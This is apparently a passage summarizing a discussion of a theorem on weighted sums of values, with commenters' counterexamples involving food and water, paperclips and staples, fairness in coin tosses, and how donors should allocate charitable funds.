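With two values, we can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with $v_1$ on one axis and $v_2$ on the other. Because policies can be mixed, the points form a region with no dents. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge, and we can draw a straight line that touches the region there and has the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

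Nisan's intended values include your own welfare, your family's welfare and the survival of civilization. On this view, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which you should always be willing to trade one value for the other. The values are therefore fungible, though the goods that serve them may not be. Suppose $v_1$ is the expected number of paperclip-and-staple pairs and $v_2$ is the expected length of string. The theorem then gives a utility such as $\min(p, s) + 2t$, where $p$ is the number of paperclips, $s$ the number of staples and $t$ the length of string. The agent trades pairs for string at a fixed rate, but a paperclip without a matching staple adds nothing to its utility.

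A commenter showed what happens if we use the goods themselves as values. Suppose you need both food and water, and you will survive for about as many days as you have units of the scarcer one. You can have 1,000 units of either or 100 units of each. A coin flip between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water gives an expected 500 units of each, so it dominates the balanced option. But you die after about a day whichever way the coin lands, while the balanced option would keep you alive for about 100 days.

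Nisan replied that the theorem assumes you want more expected food whenever the other expected values stay the same. This isn't true here, because if you had 3 units of water and no food, you would prefer 3 units of food for certain to a 50% chance of 7. The commenter then suggested changing the example so that you survive for food *times* water days. With a fixed amount of water, you would then want to maximize expected food, as the theorem assumes.

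The assumption still fails, because it applies even when only the *expected* amount of water stays the same. With 3 units of each for certain, you survive for 9 days. A coin flip between 8 units of food alone and 6 units of water alone gives the same expected water and more expected food, but you survive for 0 days. The commenter accepted this, and added that what people consider separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's average happiness, probably don't meet the assumption either. If an expected-utility maximizer does meet it for every possible lottery, its utility must be linear in its values. So for such an agent, the premises already contain the fungibility that the theorem appears to prove.

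Another objection was that the weights may depend on the options available. The agent with utility $ps$ is an example, taking the values to be expected paperclips and expected staples. Suppose it has 100 dollars to spend. If paperclips are 1 dollar each and staples are 2, it buys $(50, 25)$, which maximizes $p + 2s$, as does every other bundle that uses the whole budget. If paperclips rise to 2 dollars, it buys $(25, 25)$, which maximizes $p + s$. An agent that kept the old weights would instead buy 50 staples and no paperclips.

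Nisan answered that an agent with probabilities for the situations it may face can choose one policy for all of them, using only one set of weights. Suppose the two sets of prices are equally likely. Buying $(50, 25)$ at the old prices and $(25, 25)$ at the new ones gives an expected 37.5 paperclips and 25 staples. Buying 100 paperclips at the old prices and 50 staples at the new ones gives an expected 50 paperclips and 25 staples, so it dominates the first policy. Yet an agent that uses the goods together gets nothing from the second policy at either set of prices, so choosing a policy in advance makes the weights consistent but doesn't correct a bad choice of values.

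Even with suitable values, the theorem doesn't specify which weights to use. Wei Dai argued in a comment that we might have to find an acceptable policy by some other method before we could work out the weights, and by then we would no longer need them. He and others also noted that the agent's beliefs affect which policies are undominated. Nisan added this to the post and left open whether an agent should use its present beliefs or its earlier ones.

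Fairness causes a different problem. Someone with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to decide who gets the sweet over giving it directly to either child. A weighted average of the values of the two results can't be higher than both, so it can't represent this preference. We could include the toss in the outcome, but then a random mixture of two policies is no longer just an average of them, and the theorem's assumption about mixing fails. Nisan agreed that the theorem requires a source of randomness that doesn't affect how the agent values outcomes.

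Nisan also used the theorem to argue that small donors should usually give all their money to the single best cause. Local fungibility gives a simpler reason. Suppose two causes have 1 million and 4 million dollars, and the good each does equals the square root of its funding in dollars. Another 100 dollars adds 0.05 if given to the smaller cause, 0.025 if given to the larger, and 0.0375 if split equally. A donor with 10 million dollars should give 6.5 million to the smaller cause and 3.5 million to the larger, so that both end up with 7.5 million. Both donors can have the same non-fungible preferences, but only the small donor should give everything to one cause.
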